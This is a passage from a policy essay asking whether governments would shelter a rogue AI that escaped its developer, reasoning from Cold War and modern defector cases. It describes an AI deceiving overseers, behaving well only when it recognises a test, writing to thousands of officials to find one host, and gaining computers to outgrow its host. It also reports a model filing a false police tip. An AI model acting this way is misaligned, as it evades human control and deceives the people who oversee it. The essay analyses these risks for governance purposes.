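Wang came to the consulate a week before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, and Admiral Ellis gave up Kudirka to protect talks about flounder fishing. For the same reason, a government negotiating with a rogue AI's home state might be more likely to turn the AI away, especially if the talks are about AI.

The inference about talks is weaker than the one about retaliation. Hillary Clinton took in Chen Guangcheng just before her own talks in Beijing, and the two North Korean fishermen's confessions explain their return better than President Moon's hopes for a summit do. A host could also delay its decision about an AI. American officials could not put off deciding what to do with Wang until Xi's visit was over, but they could store an AI as a file and decide after the visit whether to run it. Talks may therefore affect when a host runs an AI more than whether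 the host keeps it.

Talks would matter most if the AI was already attacking several countries, and they would probably be about how to stop it. A host that sheltered the AI then would be betraying its partners, and might become the next target of the AI or of those partners.

### If nobody can check its sincerity

The CIA took thirteen months to answer Tolkachev, mainly because it feared a provocation. A government that heard from a rogue AI would have at least as much reason to hesitate. The message might come from a human fraudster, a developer testing its own model's behavior, or a rival intelligence service trying to get a tampered model into the government's networks. This suggests that governments would ignore or reject many genuine offers.

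The AI's abilities would be easier to check than a human volunteer's. The host could ask it to find a flaw in a piece of software and then see whether the flaw was real, without having to trust the AI. But this would not prove that the offer was genuine, because a rival service could use a capable model to deceive the host. The developer's unpublished training methods would be better evidence, since a rival would be much less willing to give them away.

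The AI's aims would be far harder to check. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites research showing that large models can already deceive their overseers and hide their real aims. An AI could serve the host faithfully until it had enough computers to do without the host. The players in RAND's exercise also wanted to better understand what might motivate a rogue AI, and the United States presumably has more expertise in this than most possible hosts.

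The host could run a thousand copies of the AI, tell each a different story and compare their behaviour, which the CIA could not do with Nosenko. But the results would not be independent, because every copy is the same model. If the model can recognise a test and behave well in it, all the copies may do the same.

A government that distrusts an AI therefore has good reason to restrict it, but little reason to delete it, because it can keep the weights on a machine with no outside connection while it decides whether to trust the AI. The CIA could not safely have made Tolkachev wait five years for a decision.

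### If it has already done harm

South Korea cited sixteen killings to justify returning the fishermen, and Clinton cited Wang's brutality to defend how he was treated. A record of harm gives a government a respectable reason to refuse a defector and makes accepting one embarrassing. Few governments would want to admit that they were protecting the AI in RAND's scenario after it had killed 26 people.

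Whether a state would refuse depends largely on whom the AI harmed. Venezuela offered Snowden asylum despite the American charges, and a government hostile to the United States might not mind that an AI had broken into American networks. It might even see the break-in as proof of the AI's skill. The abilities that make an AI dangerous are often ones a government would want, whereas the fishermen's crimes did not make them more useful to South Korea. This prediction therefore holds mainly when the AI has hurt the host country's own people, or so many people elsewhere that no government would defend it.

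A host could also say that it was holding the AI for study. Nobody could easily show otherwise, and it might be partly true.

### Who would answer first

Coast Guard officers in Boston sent Kudirka back, and Border Patrol agents near New Orleans sent Miroslav Medvid back, before anyone in Washington understood what was happening. Vasili Mitrokhin may have got no further than the front desk of an American embassy. A rogue AI would probably also get its first answer from someone with no instructions. The 2009 American guidance on walk-ins starts with a weapons search, so it would be little help to an official who received a strange e-mail.

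A state might turn down a rogue AI's offer without any person making that decision. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the site's handlers or software marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident unacceptable. A sincere offer from a rogue AI could easily be marked as spam too.

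A company could also shelter an AI by accident. A cloud provider may know little more about a customer than how it pays. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests stricter identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work websites, to make it harder for a rogue AI to spread. Without such checks, an AI could run in a country for months before the government knew it was there and could decide whether to shelter it.

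One wrong refusal was enough to put Kudirka in a labour camp. But a rogue AI could write to thousands of officials and companies, so it might find shelter even if all but one careless recipient refused.

A rogue AI needs only one host, so its chances depend on how many governments could take it in. Suppose that each of 20 governments has a 90 percent chance of refusing, and that they decide independently. The chance that all 20 refuse is about 12 percent. If only three governments have enough chips to be worth asking, the chance that all of them refuse is about 73 percent. Governments would not decide independently, since the origin state would press all of them at once, as the United States did over Snowden. But a rogue AI could still have a good chance of finding a host even if nearly every state turned it away.

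### No duty to let it stay

Non-refoulement, the duty not to return refugees to danger, protects people. Current refugee law does not cover AI systems, so a state could delete or return one without breaking the Refugee Convention.

States may even have a legal duty not to shelter a rogue AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that governments must protect people from catastrophic harm by AI, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. A state that failed to do this could in some cases be breaking international law. On that view, giving a dangerous AI more computers would be harder to defend legally than deleting it. The argument is plausible, but the duty would be difficult to enforce against a government that kept its copy of the AI secret.

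Public opinion would probably not protect the AI either. Kudirka's return caused an outcry, but a government that deleted an AI would probably face much less protest, so refusing an AI would do little damage to the host's reputation.

That could change if many people came to think that AI systems had rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) considers treating them as legal persons with fundamental rights. A developer could then no longer recall a dangerous model in a way that violated those rights. A host that wanted to keep a stolen or escaped model could cite the model's rights as a pretext.

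The same article suggests that models might be more likely to comply with a recall if they were confident that the recall would respect their rights. Wang similarly left the consulate partly because someone in Beijing was willing to hear him. An origin state might get a rogue AI back more easily if it offered something better than deletion, though it could not be sure that every copy had accepted.

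### A guest that could harm its host

The earlier decision rule left out the harm a guest could do. For a powerful AI, that harm might matter more than everything else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI would be worth 1,000 points to the host if its offer were genuine, and that the chance of this is 50 percent. The expected gain is 500 points, or 400 after subtracting 100 for custody, retaliation and damage to the host's reputation. Suppose also that the host would lose 10,000 points in a disaster in which the AI turned on it. The host should then accept only if doing so raises the chance of disaster by less than 400/10,000, or 4 percentage points.

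| Situation | Chance of disaster if the host refuses | Chance if it accepts | Increase | Better choice for the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other copies exist | 0% | 9% | 9 points | Refuse |
| Many copies are already loose | 6% | 9% | 3 points | Accept |

A selfish host's reason to refuse depends on how much danger it would add by accepting. If other copies of the AI are already loose, refusal removes less of the danger, so the host has less reason to refuse. But the host might easily underestimate how much it was adding. It would be supplying data centres, networks and electricity, which Gruetzemacher thinks are among the things a rogue AI would need to survive.

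The host might also ignore harm to others. If a disaster did 10,000 points of harm worldwide but only 1,000 to the host, the host would tolerate an increase of up to 40 percentage points in the chance of disaster. This problem would largely disappear if the disaster could kill everyone, because the host would lose as much as anybody.

Storing a rogue AI's weights without running them adds very little danger at first, so even a cautious government could find it worthwhile. But someone might later steal the file, or a less careful government might inherit it.

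### The case that states would refuse

The best reason to expect states to refuse is self-preservation. A human defector depends on the host for money, a home and protection, and the host can lock him up if he misbehaves. An AI with copies elsewhere would have much less to fear. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that such a system "might be impossible to deter or threaten". A government that gave the AI computers could strengthen an enemy it could not later punish.

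*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could end up ruling over states if it escaped human control. China would have no more reason to want that than the United States would. The paper adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would make it less tempted to risk sheltering an American one.

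By Erik Scott's account, the Cold War superpowers both restricted defection even while they competed for defectors, so there is a precedent for rivals cooperating on this. Governments could have a stronger common interest in stopping AI systems from playing them off against each other. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to cooperate with China as soon as they knew the attacker was an AI.

A host that had the AI's weights could also get much of the benefit without making a deal with the AI. It could try to retrain the weights or learn from them.

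All this depends on officials recognising the danger. In the exercise, the AI had already killed people and was seizing factories. An AI that arrived with a polite offer and a useful sample of its work would look more like Tolkachev than like an invader, and officials might worry more about missing an opportunity.

### The case that a state would accept

A rogue AI could offer a state far more than any human defector could. Tolkachev was one person, and he saved the US Air Force an estimated $2 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and runs as 10,000 copies. A state that was behind in AI might think that such an AI could help it catch up with its rivals.

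Some companies already seem keen to learn from their rivals' models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

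If the accusation is right, those firms would probably be glad to have the weights of an American model, because they would then have the model itself rather than imitations of its answers. But a country that can already learn so much from a model's outputs has slightly less reason to shelter the model, because it would gain less by doing so.

Fear could also make governments accept a risk that outsiders would find absurd. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. A host might reason that if it refused the AI, a rival would take it. The host would then have less reason to refuse, even if it thought the AI dangerous.

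The states most willing to shelter a rogue AI might be the least able to. Venezuela offered Snowden asylum but did not get him out of Moscow. Similarly, a small state that wanted to defy Washington might lack the chips to run an advanced AI on a useful scale, though it could still run a few copies, or store one and sell it. The states with the most chips are more likely to have good models of their own and to be threatened by other powers.

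A capable rival of the origin state seems more likely to refuse the AI publicly and secretly keep a copy than to shelter it fully or actually delete it. The host could then deny everything, study the AI and leave the dangerous decision for later. The AI would not get what it asked for, but the refusal would be much less final than those Kudirka and Medvid received. Officials who felt they were losing could switch the copy on during a war or after a change of government.
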